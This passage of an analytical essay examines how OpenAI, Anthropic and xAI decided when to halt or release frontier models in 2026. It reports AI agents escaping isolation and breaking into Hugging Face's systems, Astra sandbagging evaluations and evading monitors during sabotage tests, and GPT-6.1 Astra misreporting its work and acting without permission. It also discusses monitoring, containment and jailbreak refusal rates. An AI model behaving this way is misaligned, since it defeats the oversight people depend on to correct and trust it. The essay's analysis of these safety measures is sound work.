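In line with the cost formula, the framework requires less evidence for less burdensome actions. OpenAI tests any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold. It sets indicative scores in advance, and a model that reaches them "may have reached" the threshold. When a model "appears likely to cross" the threshold, OpenAI starts work on the safeguards. It requires them once the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, judges that the model has crossed.

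The group can find that a model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The list of options is not exhaustive, but it does not include treating a model as High or Critical without finding that it has crossed the threshold. The rule for Critical also requires additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI has "forecasted to reach" that level.

OpenAI wants its evaluations to have both high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few misses). The framework does not specify which takes priority when a test cannot achieve both. It also treats the best performance testers elicit as a lower bound on what a model can do. AI Lab Watch's critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that ruling out a danger requires an upper bound. A developer can estimate one by adding a safety margin to its results, but the framework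 does not mention such a margin.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding tests and consulting outside experts. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology as a precaution.

There was no proof that the agent gave novices meaningful help with a biological threat. The most direct evidence would have been a trial with human participants, like Anthropic's, but the Future of Life Institute listed no such trial at OpenAI that year. Even a good trial might not have settled the matter because, as AI Lab Watch points out, the High threshold does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them.

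As a precaution, OpenAI applied the High safeguards to the agent as it would to a model that had demonstrably crossed the High threshold. Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, but its policy committed it to act when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI had no equivalent rule, so its precaution was closer to a choice.

OpenAI made its first High designation in cybersecurity in February 2026, for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and again called it a precaution. The company had not established that the model removed the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. OpenAI has since described a layered defence against cyber misuse that combines trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of abuse. It says it has strengthened this defence with each launch since GPT-5.3-Codex.

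OpenAI's wording then became firmer. In August 2026, it stated that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High and not at Critical, which places Sol above one threshold and below the next. In September, it still used the weaker wording for the February model, writing that it had "treated" the model as High. OpenAI did not mention in the August statement that the first of these designations had been a precaution.

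### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

A precautionary High designation disrupts OpenAI's plans relatively little, because the release can go ahead once the safeguards are ready. Critical was a harder case because the framework called for a halt. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of preliminary tests. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) went slightly further, stating that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The finding followed on 1 September.

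| | 7 August | 18 August | 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "cannot rule out" Critical | "may meet" Critical | "we now believe Astra meets" Critical |
| Published evidence | Preliminary tests and expert opinion, no scores | Still preliminary, no scores | Benchmark results and expert-led attacks on hardened software |
| Work inside OpenAI | Paused where it fell short of new security controls | Many workloads still paused | Largest training run restarted, some small experiments held back |
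| Release | Safeguard testing scaled up | No date given | Planned "soon", with limited access to cyber abilities |

Two days after the finding, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, omitted the qualifier too, stating that the model "meets our Critical threshold".

The main change over the 25 days was in the evidence. OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100 per cent. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control of the program far more often than Sol, with far less computation. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

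Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a complete attack that ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are serious, but they do not match every part of the definition. Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems "without human intervention". The published examples come from browser software and one operating system, and "expert-led" does not specify how much the experts guided the model. OpenAI's plain-language version of the threshold is looser, since it refers to a model that works "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs occasional hints meets that description but not the formal one.

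A High model might also manage the browser attack, because High already includes automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A test result is evidence for Critical only to the extent that a High model would be unlikely to produce it. If OpenAI had thought it 20 per cent likely in early August that the model had reached Critical, and 90 per cent likely by September, the new evidence would have had to be 36 times as likely from a Critical model as from a High one. The unreported flaws in hardened software could have accounted for much of that increase, but the perfect score on known flaws could not. OpenAI may well have had further evidence that it didn't publish, since details of working attacks are dangerous to release and the framework allows a "holistic judgment" based on everything available.

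The framework's definition uses "or", so either exploiting new flaws or executing novel attacks is enough to meet the threshold. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, a syndicated report of OpenAI's press call, describes the threshold as requiring both. If both were necessary, the case would be much weaker, because the examples in the September post mostly concern exploiting new flaws.

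Later results seem to strengthen the finding. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, released to vetted customers in November, to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. The model also helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. GPT-6 Cyber is a specialised model, so these results are only indirect evidence about Astra, but they suggest that OpenAI's models had reached this range of ability by the autumn. Mozilla's rating is at least an outside check on the Firefox results.

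### Whether the safeguards changed with the wording

OpenAI introduced most of its internal safeguards when it became unsure whether Astra had a critical level of ability. On 7 August it announced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and tools, and better protection for the files that contain the model. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. By 18 August it required its strictest security for all Astra work because, it said, Astra "may have" a critical level of ability.

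The September designation added little to this. OpenAI wrote that a Critical model "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release", but the development safeguards it described were largely the ones it had introduced in August. Work on the models became less restricted as the finding became firmer, because more of the work now met the new security requirements. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), at some point before the release the company also required each Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and at first restricted its own staff's access.

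The new measures in September mostly applied to customers. Astra refuses harmful requests more reliably, applies a stricter limit to accounts that OpenAI considers risky, and runs under monitors that can stop unauthorised actions. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber abilities. On 7 August, OpenAI had started preparing to release a model with Critical abilities by scaling up its testing of safeguards, so it would probably have applied many of these measures even if the doubt had remained.

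Taking precautions under uncertainty has greater drawbacks in cybersecurity than it did for Claude Opus 4, because the skills needed to break into a system are also used to find flaws that its owner needs to repair. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate defensive work by agencies and businesses. Monitoring alone uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers. These drawbacks raise the cut-off for acting, but a danger that OpenAI confirmed within a month was presumably well above any reasonable cut-off.

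The change of wording could have mattered most for whether OpenAI had to halt development. If OpenAI had found on 7 August that Astra was Critical, the framework, read strictly, would have required it to stop developing the model until it had specified suitable safeguards. The framework attaches no such requirement to "cannot rule out", and OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. By the time it made the finding, it could describe the safeguards in the same post.

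This may be how the process should work, since the framework calls for OpenAI to begin work on safeguards before a formal finding. But it also gives a company a reason to leave a model in the doubtful category until the safeguards are ready. Nothing published shows that OpenAI did this, and 25 days is not long for such tests.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard at all. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 1 September the announcement still linked to the April 2025 version, where the standard was blank. The post describes the protections OpenAI chose for Astra, not a rule that the next model would have to satisfy.

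### What counts as "sufficiently minimize"

Once a model has passed either level, the decision depends on whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To "minimize" a risk ordinarily means to make it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" weakens that to small enough, and the framework gives no figure for how small. The Safety Advisory Group must also be "confident" that the safeguards meet this test before it recommends a release. The framework gives no figure for confidence either, so the group could honestly use the word whether it was 70 or 99 per cent sure.

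AI Lab Watch's central criticism is that the framework states no level of assurance. Without one, it argues, the framework "isn't much of a commitment", and the phrase about sufficiently minimising the risk conveys almost nothing, because anyone would want that for any dangerous ability. The review also notes that OpenAI lists several claims that could support a release but requires only "one or more" of them for each route to harm.

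OpenAI had presented the same text as an improvement on this point. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. The main requirement is a Safeguards Report for the advisory group. The report must list the ways severe harm could happen, match each to a safeguard, present evidence that the safeguard works, and estimate the residual risk. OpenAI must also choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach.

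This answers part of the criticism. A reviewer with such a report can see which route to harm has weak protection, and a pass mark for each safeguard is a constraint if someone sets it before the test. But the framework gives no pass marks and OpenAI sets them case by case, so the reports organise the evidence without establishing how much is enough.

The Astra figures show why that matters. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. The September post does not state what rate OpenAI had required. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would get through at least once with probability

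$$1-0.915^{20} \approx 0.83.$$

Refusals are only the first layer of protection. Suppose that classifiers stop 99 per cent of the attempts that get past them. Each attempt would then have less than a one in 1,000 chance of success. If attempts were independent, which real ones are not, someone who could make 1,000 of them without losing the account would still have a 57 per cent chance of at least one success. Whether that is sufficient depends on how quickly OpenAI bans such accounts and how much harm one success can do, neither of which can be determined from a refusal rate or from the phrase.

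OpenAI also stated no stronger public standard for safety than for danger. On 1 September it wrote that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold and that it believed the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Kent's table would put "we believe" at about 75 per cent, though OpenAI may have been much surer. A 75 per cent chance that a model is dangerous is ample reason to apply safeguards, but declaring those safeguards adequate at the same level of confidence would leave a one-in-four chance that they are not, which is far too high.

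But OpenAI also reported at launch that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI considered this mostly a warning about future models, since Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol when nobody asked it to. A hidden ability to underperform would make it harder to rule out Critical for a later model that scored low, but it doesn't weaken the Critical finding, which rests on things the model did. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

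What counts as "sufficiently" can also depend on competitors' behaviour. When the advisory group judges a release, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. A separate clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done so, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The burden of proof favours caution, since OpenAI cannot lower its safeguards if it is unsure what the rival has done. AI Lab Watch approved of the clause but doubted that OpenAI would keep to it.

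### The promised rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together. Constantin reported that one reason was OpenAI's failure to monitor a model that, during a test in July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had therefore erred before any threshold finding, when it decided which models to monitor.

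OpenAI's August remedy avoids the question of thresholds, because staff don't have to decide whether a model is dangerous. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools that involve models "of Sol capability or higher", so staff only have to compare a new model with one they know. If they underestimate the new model again, the rule will fail in the same way.

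OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the start of December 2026. The closest thing to it is the company's November post on managing risk, which describes safety cases and "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" as new requirements. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". Safety cases improve on the 2025 approach because they require the company to set out its argument, but the threshold is still worded as "sufficient". The Safety Advisory Group's role is also worded less firmly. In 2025 the group was responsible for assessing each deployment's safeguards, while the November post says OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

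OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, have proposed a standard for the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December. Companies would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of ability. This is stricter than waiting for a finding that a model has passed that level, but the proposal does not specify how this would be enforced.

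The levels would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and partly on other tests. Such a score would leave less room for argument about whether a model had crossed a level. Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has released come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. People would still have to judge whether a given score marks a dangerous model, and "adequate" is as open to interpretation as "sufficiently".

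## What evidence stops a training run or a release, and what restarts it

At Anthropic and OpenAI, whether work stops on a model found to be dangerous also depends on what the company knows about its competitors. Anthropic's 2026 commitments to delay apply only when it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model or, in other cases, "strong evidence" about competitors. If Anthropic is unsure about other companies, it is therefore free to continue.

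OpenAI's clause on rivals has the opposite default, since OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place when it is unsure what a rival has done. The clause also covers a rival's public release, which other companies can examine, while Anthropic has to judge models that rivals may still be training in private.

Anthropic also needs its evidence to cover every competitor at once. Suppose it has five serious rivals and its judgements about them are independent. If it is 95 per cent sure of each that it will not soon have a highly capable model, it can be only about 77 per cent sure that none of them will. To be 95 per cent sure about all five, it would have to be about 99 per cent sure about each. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*,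 an Associated Press report. In such an industry, that much confidence would be unusual, and if "soon" covers the next half year, the commitment would almost never apply.

The companies don't know much about one another's protections either. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that OpenAI increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories meet comparable standards. OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards when it lacks this knowledge, while Anthropic's commitments don't require a delay when Anthropic lacks similar knowledge.

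### Why a pause depends on rivals

Anthropic's main argument against stopping alone is that doing so may only hand the lead to a less careful company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes the company's view that rivals would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need to verify that the others "have actually stopped". Anthropic compares this with arms control, where governments took decades to build trust and the means of verification. It thinks AI is harder because companies can conceal training runs more easily.

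In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. If those tools included a way to check on other companies' training, they could supply the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's commitments require.

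Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives two further reasons against a pause, which do not depend on rivals: AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it "ever came to believe differently". This puts the burden of proof on doubters, since work continues until someone persuades the company that AI can't be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei thinks it would not be, Anthropic's decision not to pause doesn't depend on evidence about competitors.

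Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, worries about self-interest and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slower pace. A company in that position gains from concluding that its rivals are too close for it to stop.

The cost formula gives some idea of how much evidence about rivals a delay ought to need. As before, *p* is the probability that the model is past the threshold, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a needless halt. Let *q* be the probability that a rival would soon cause the same harm anyway. A delay prevents harm only in the remaining cases, so it is worthwhile when

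$$pM(1-q) > (1-p)F.$$

In the earlier example, a miss was 1.9 times as bad as a needless halt. If the company is 80 per cent sure that its model is past the threshold, it should delay as long as *q* is below about 87 per cent. If it is only 50 per cent sure, it should delay as long as *q* is below about 47 per cent. Requiring "clear evidence" that no competitor is close means requiring a *q* near zero, which is far stricter. The stricter requirement makes sense only if a pause would do actual harm by putting a worse company in front. Anthropic believes it might, but then the policy should depend on how likely that harm is. The "clear evidence" standard treats a moderate chance of harm like a near certainty.

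### Four halts in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several companies bypassed their restrictions during training or testing and reached outside systems. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed work four times between August and November, though not always because of such an incident.

| What stopped | Trigger | Stated condition for resuming | Length | Published cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release, August | The Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber abilities | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring; for the largest run, also "more evidence of alignment" | Two weeks; the largest run restarted by 1 September | None |
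| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, after 20 September | A model in training got past its network isolation | Safety and security work to meet OpenAI's standards | 11 days | None |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Worse results than its predecessor on alignment tests | None for this version | Permanent for this version | None |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, November | No incident; a higher standard that Anthropic chose for itself | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security | At least six weeks, to January | None |

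Pretraining is the long first stage of training, before a new model can do anything useful. Reinforcement learning is a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from how its attempts are scored.

The August conditions combined tasks that could be marked complete with a judgement that nobody outside OpenAI could check. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI strengthened its research environments, had testers attack them, and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. For the largest run, it also wanted to train and evaluate on a smaller scale until it had more evidence of alignment (that the model acts as its developers intend), but it did not specify how much more. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, told reporters that work would stop for "as long as it takes"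 to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Requiring a standard to be met before work restarts is safer than setting a date, provided that the company doesn't adjust the standard as the wait gets longer.

OpenAI published a precise stopping rule for single alerts. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to determine that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Anyone reading the logs afterwards could tell whether staff had followed the rule. But it covers one activity at a time, so a pattern of small incidents would not trigger it if staff explained each one within 30 minutes.

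The September halt was broader. IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese report of OpenAI's November post on managing risk, states that the halt lasted 11 days and that OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Unlike a high score on a hacking test, which suggests what a model might do, a breach disproves the claim that the isolation works, and OpenAI could act on that without knowing whether the model had passed any capability threshold.

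Anthropic delayed its next model until January without such a trigger. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company wanted time to protect its model weights (the files that contain a model) and to improve alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident or "credible concern" was behind the decision, and reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Read literally, that condition is cautious, because the delay would continue if Anthropic were undecided. But it also lets the company accept any evidence as sufficient.

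The written commitments to delay do not explain Anthropic's choice to wait, since by Amodei's own account rivals were only months behind or ahead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, points out that the company's share prospectus had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in late October, and reprints the accusation that Anthropic had missed its schedule and passed the delay off as restraint. The prospectus described the postponement as protection against theft of the weights, which fits Amodei's account. But when a company publishes no criterion for restarting, it is hard for outsiders to tell a safety delay from a late project.

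All four decisions were made without proof that a model was dangerous, and the formula suggests that this was reasonable for the temporary halts. In the earlier example, a halt was worthwhile above a probability of about 34 per cent. If that halt would last a year and its losses build up evenly, a needless two-week pause causes only a 26th of the losses. If the work done in those two weeks also has a 50 per cent chance of removing the danger, the cut-off falls to about 4 per cent. Someone who would want strong evidence for a year-long halt could therefore accept "may meet" as grounds for a two-week pause.

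Restarting needs a different calculation, because the company has already paid for the weeks behind it. Let *c* be the cost of one more week, and *d* the amount by which that week's work should reduce the probability of restarting a dangerous run. Waiting is worthwhile while

$$dM > c.$$

If a miss would be 500 times as bad as a week's delay, the company should keep waiting as long as another week is likely to reduce the probability of a miss by more than 0.2 percentage points. Under this rule, even a fairly confident company can restart too early if another week of work would still find a lot. For the three temporary halts, neither company's stated conditions for resuming included how much more it expected to learn by waiting.

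### Judging a model against its predecessor

OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did worse in two areas than GPT-6 Astra, which the company had released less than a month before. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the newer model was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. She said it also pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

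An absolute bar is a fixed limit that every model must meet, such as giving the user a false report in no more than 0.5 per cent of tasks. Under a relative bar, the new model must do at least as well as the old one. A model can pass either bar and fail the other. If the old model gives false reports in 0.2 per cent of tasks and the new one in 0.4 per cent, the new model passes the absolute bar but fails the relative one. If the old model's rate is 2 per cent and the new one's is 1 per cent, the new model passes the relative bar but fails the absolute one.

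The relative bar has several advantages. Developers do not need to know which rate is dangerous, and if both models are given the same tests, some of the tests' faults affect both scores equally. The old model has also been used outside the laboratory, so developers have some idea what its score meant in practice. And if the old model was barely acceptable, the comparison is enough to rule out a worse one.

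That reasoning depends on an earlier absolute judgement. OpenAI had to accept GPT-6 Astra before using it as a baseline, and if that was a mistake, the comparison carries it forward. Small allowances also accumulate. If a developer lets each model misbehave up to 10 per cent more often than the last, because differences of that size could be chance, the model after ten releases could misbehave about 2.6 times as often as the first. Even at a steady rate of misbehaviour, a new model can do more harm if customers give it ten times as many tasks, or more dangerous ones.

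OpenAI has not published the scores or the size of the drop that ruled out a release. In November, it explained that it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which implies some kind of bar beyond the comparison. Altman had called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that customers wanted but its safety staff opposed. OpenAI also gave up relatively little by dropping this model, because its predecessor had only just gone on sale and OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and build later models from it.

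### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

On 29 September, nine days after the breach that led to the second halt, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether reinforcement learning should go ahead. It wants the documentation for each run to approach a safety case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of measures:

- **Alignment.** Developers clean up the training data and the automatic graders so that a model earns nothing by cheating. They also track whether it recognises that it is in a test, and set thresholds that block a run.
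- **Containment.** Teams use versions of the model saved during training to attack its own isolated environment, and then close the gaps they find.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misaligned actions with high recall. It can alert a member of staff and pause the run automatically.

When developers aim for high recall, meaning few missed problems, they usually get more false alarms. Developers who use an automatic pause accept this trade-off, because the run stops before anyone has shown that something is wrong. All four halts lacked published cut-offs, which developers could supply by disclosing their blocking thresholds.

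The guidelines also have OpenAI record dissents through "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain how. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all approve the run. Any of them can therefore stop it, but the check is weaker if all three read the same summary. Mowshowitz thought the list was a good target, though not a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also wanted OpenAI to count blocked attempts at forbidden actions as incidents, since the guidelines leave them out. If only successful breaches count, a model could keep trying to get out without triggering a stopping rule, as long as containment held.

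OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. The guidelines cover only training, while the staged reviews OpenAI described in November also cover use by its staff and the public.

OpenAI needs different evidence at each of these stages. During training, when it is least sure of the model's alignment, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. It now believes that frontier training should take place without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Training can therefore start on good evidence about the isolation and monitoring, even if there is very little about the model itself. Once employees can connect the model to real systems, OpenAI has to rely more on the model's alignment and on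 controls built into the product. By then it needs evidence about the model itself, and good behavior in a sealed environment provides only some of it.

OpenAI judges its layers of protection together, but their failure rates can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. Three independent layers that each fail 5 per cent of the time will all fail about once in 8,000 attempts. If something else has a 1 per cent chance of defeating all three, such as a model that can tell when it is being watched, the combined failure rate is about 1 per cent, or 80 times as high. A safety case that lists the layers without examining what they have in common leaves out nearly all of that risk.

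### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei's essay and the post by Altman and Brockman, published on the same day, both propose conditions that would apply to every developer. Such conditions would remove part of the reason for making a pause depend on what rivals do.

Amodei wants the US Congress to require risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy frontier models. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Regulators could block training or release only if they judged the risk unacceptable, which puts the burden of proof on them.

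Amodei's other two principles put less of the burden of proof on the regulator. Under one, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model with significantly greater abilities to improve future models. The wait would require evidence only that the model was new and much more capable, not that it was dangerous, and would give time to study it. According to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend the wait, so the burden would return to the regulator when the period ended. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposes for the law. He would also block models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The developer would presumably have to show the improvement, but "corresponding" does not specify how much safety a given gain in ability requires.

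Altman and Brockman put the burden on the developer at every threshold, though they concede that applying the standards will always take some judgement. For the first threshold, they suggest testing monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. They chose it because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. OpenAI had found Astra harder to monitor than the model before it, so this condition could stop a developer in practice.

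The proposal builds on an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He wants developers to agree in advance on the monitoring improvements they must make before crossing each threshold, according to the summary in News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This would address the main weakness of the 2026 halts, in which the company that wanted to resume also decided, during the halt, what would be enough to do so. Altman and Brockman cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason to apply the same rules to all developers.

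Critics objected to Amodei's plan for opposite reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that the plan does nothing to check the officials who could shut AI work down, Freedom Bunker reports. Others found it too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A permanent ban needs no condition for restarting, though someone would still have to decide, on imperfect evidence, whether a system was too powerful. Mowshowitz supported several of the principles but asked who would decide what a risk assessment must contain and whether it was good enough. He doubted that a law could specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game.

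### How sure a safety case must be

Companies in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say that a safety case applies to "a given context", so an argument that a model is safe to train in isolation does not show that it is safe to release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. A developer must then decide how much risk is acceptable and how sure it must be that the risk is no greater.

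These interact, because an argument can be wrong. Suppose a safety case concludes that the chance of catastrophe is at most *y*, and that there is a probability *x* that the argument is unsound. If it is unsound, the chance could be as high as some worst value *h*. The total risk is then at most

$$(1-x)y + xh.$$

A safety case might claim that a training run has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the reviewers are 99 per cent sure of the argument, and think the chance could be as high as 1 in 10 if the argument fails. The total chance could then be about 0.11 per cent, or 11 times the claimed figure, mostly because of doubt about the argument. If the reviewers can't put any limit on the chance of catastrophe when the argument fails, they have to count it as 1, and the total could be about 1 per cent. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright derived the formula for this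 last calculation in 2007, for safety cases in computer engineering. By their formula, a claim of 1 in 10,000 supports an overall limit of 1 in 1,000 only if the reviewers are at least 99.91 per cent sure of it.

Strengthening the claim from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would therefore barely reduce the total if the reviewers were still only 99 per cent sure. Reducing *h* helps much more. If staff can stop a run quickly, a mistake about the model is less likely to end in catastrophe, and the company can proceed with less confidence in the model itself. With an *h* of 1 in 100, the total in the example falls to about 0.02 per cent. But this works only if staff can still stop the run when the rest of the argument has failed, and a model that has deceived its evaluators may also be able to evade the people watching for a reason to stop it.

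Reviewers still have difficulty judging how confident they should be in a safety case. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model lacked the ability to help with cyberattacks. They used language models in place of experts in a version of the Delphi method, where participants make separate estimates, see one another's reasons and revise. They found confidence hard to quantify, though working through the estimates could improve the safety case. Averaging opinions also doesn't correct a mistaken assumption that the reviewers share.

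A developer could also measure how good its reviewers are at finding flaws by planting 20 in a draft safety case and having people who don't know about them review it. If the reviewers find 16 of the planted flaws (80 per cent) and 8 real ones, the draft probably had about 10 real flaws, of which about 2 remain. Software engineers have used this method to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. The estimate is probably too low, because planted flaws tend to be easier to spot than the ones nobody has thought of.

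A company can test some claims in a safety case, such as the claim that the isolation holds, by counting failures over repeated runs. If the isolation holds in each of 300 similar runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The same calculation applies to the 16 staff who all answered no in Anthropic's survey. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. After a breach and a repair, the count goes back to zero because the old runs took place in a different system. OpenAI could not have rebuilt such a record in 11 days, so when it resumed training, its confidence had to come mostly from understanding what had gone wrong and from trying to break the repair.

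## Thresholds stated as numbers: xAI, Google DeepMind, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the EU code

OpenAI and Anthropic published no cut-offs for their halts in 2026, and much of the argument about their decisions is over the meaning of words such as "sufficient" and "likely". A numerical threshold should leave less to argue about. The developer names a test, sets a cut-off score, and commits to an action if the model's score crosses it. Anyone who knows the score can then tell whether the company should have acted.

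The cut-off normally has to be lower than the score at which the developer thinks the danger begins. Test results contain chance error, and a model may improve before the next round of tests. Let *c* be the score judged dangerous, *g* the largest gain expected between rounds, and *σ* the standard error of the score. To be roughly 95 per cent sure that a model just under the cut-off *a* will not reach *c* before the next tests, the developer needs

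$$a = c - g - 1.645\,\sigma.$$

If the danger begins at 80 per cent, scores gain up to 15 points between rounds, and the standard error is 4 points, the cut-off should be about 58 per cent. The allowance for chance error depends heavily on the size of the test. For a model that gets half the answers right, it is less than 3 points on a test of 1,000 questions but about 24 points on a test of 12 tasks. To use the formula, a developer must also know *c* and *g*, and Anthropic abandoned its sixfold buffer after finding that it could not make such predictions with confidence.

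### xAI's two pass marks

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, skipped the margin and published two plain pass marks. They date from xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August, and were still in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that December. To be released, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal test that xAI built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also had to have a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test of 1,000 questions.

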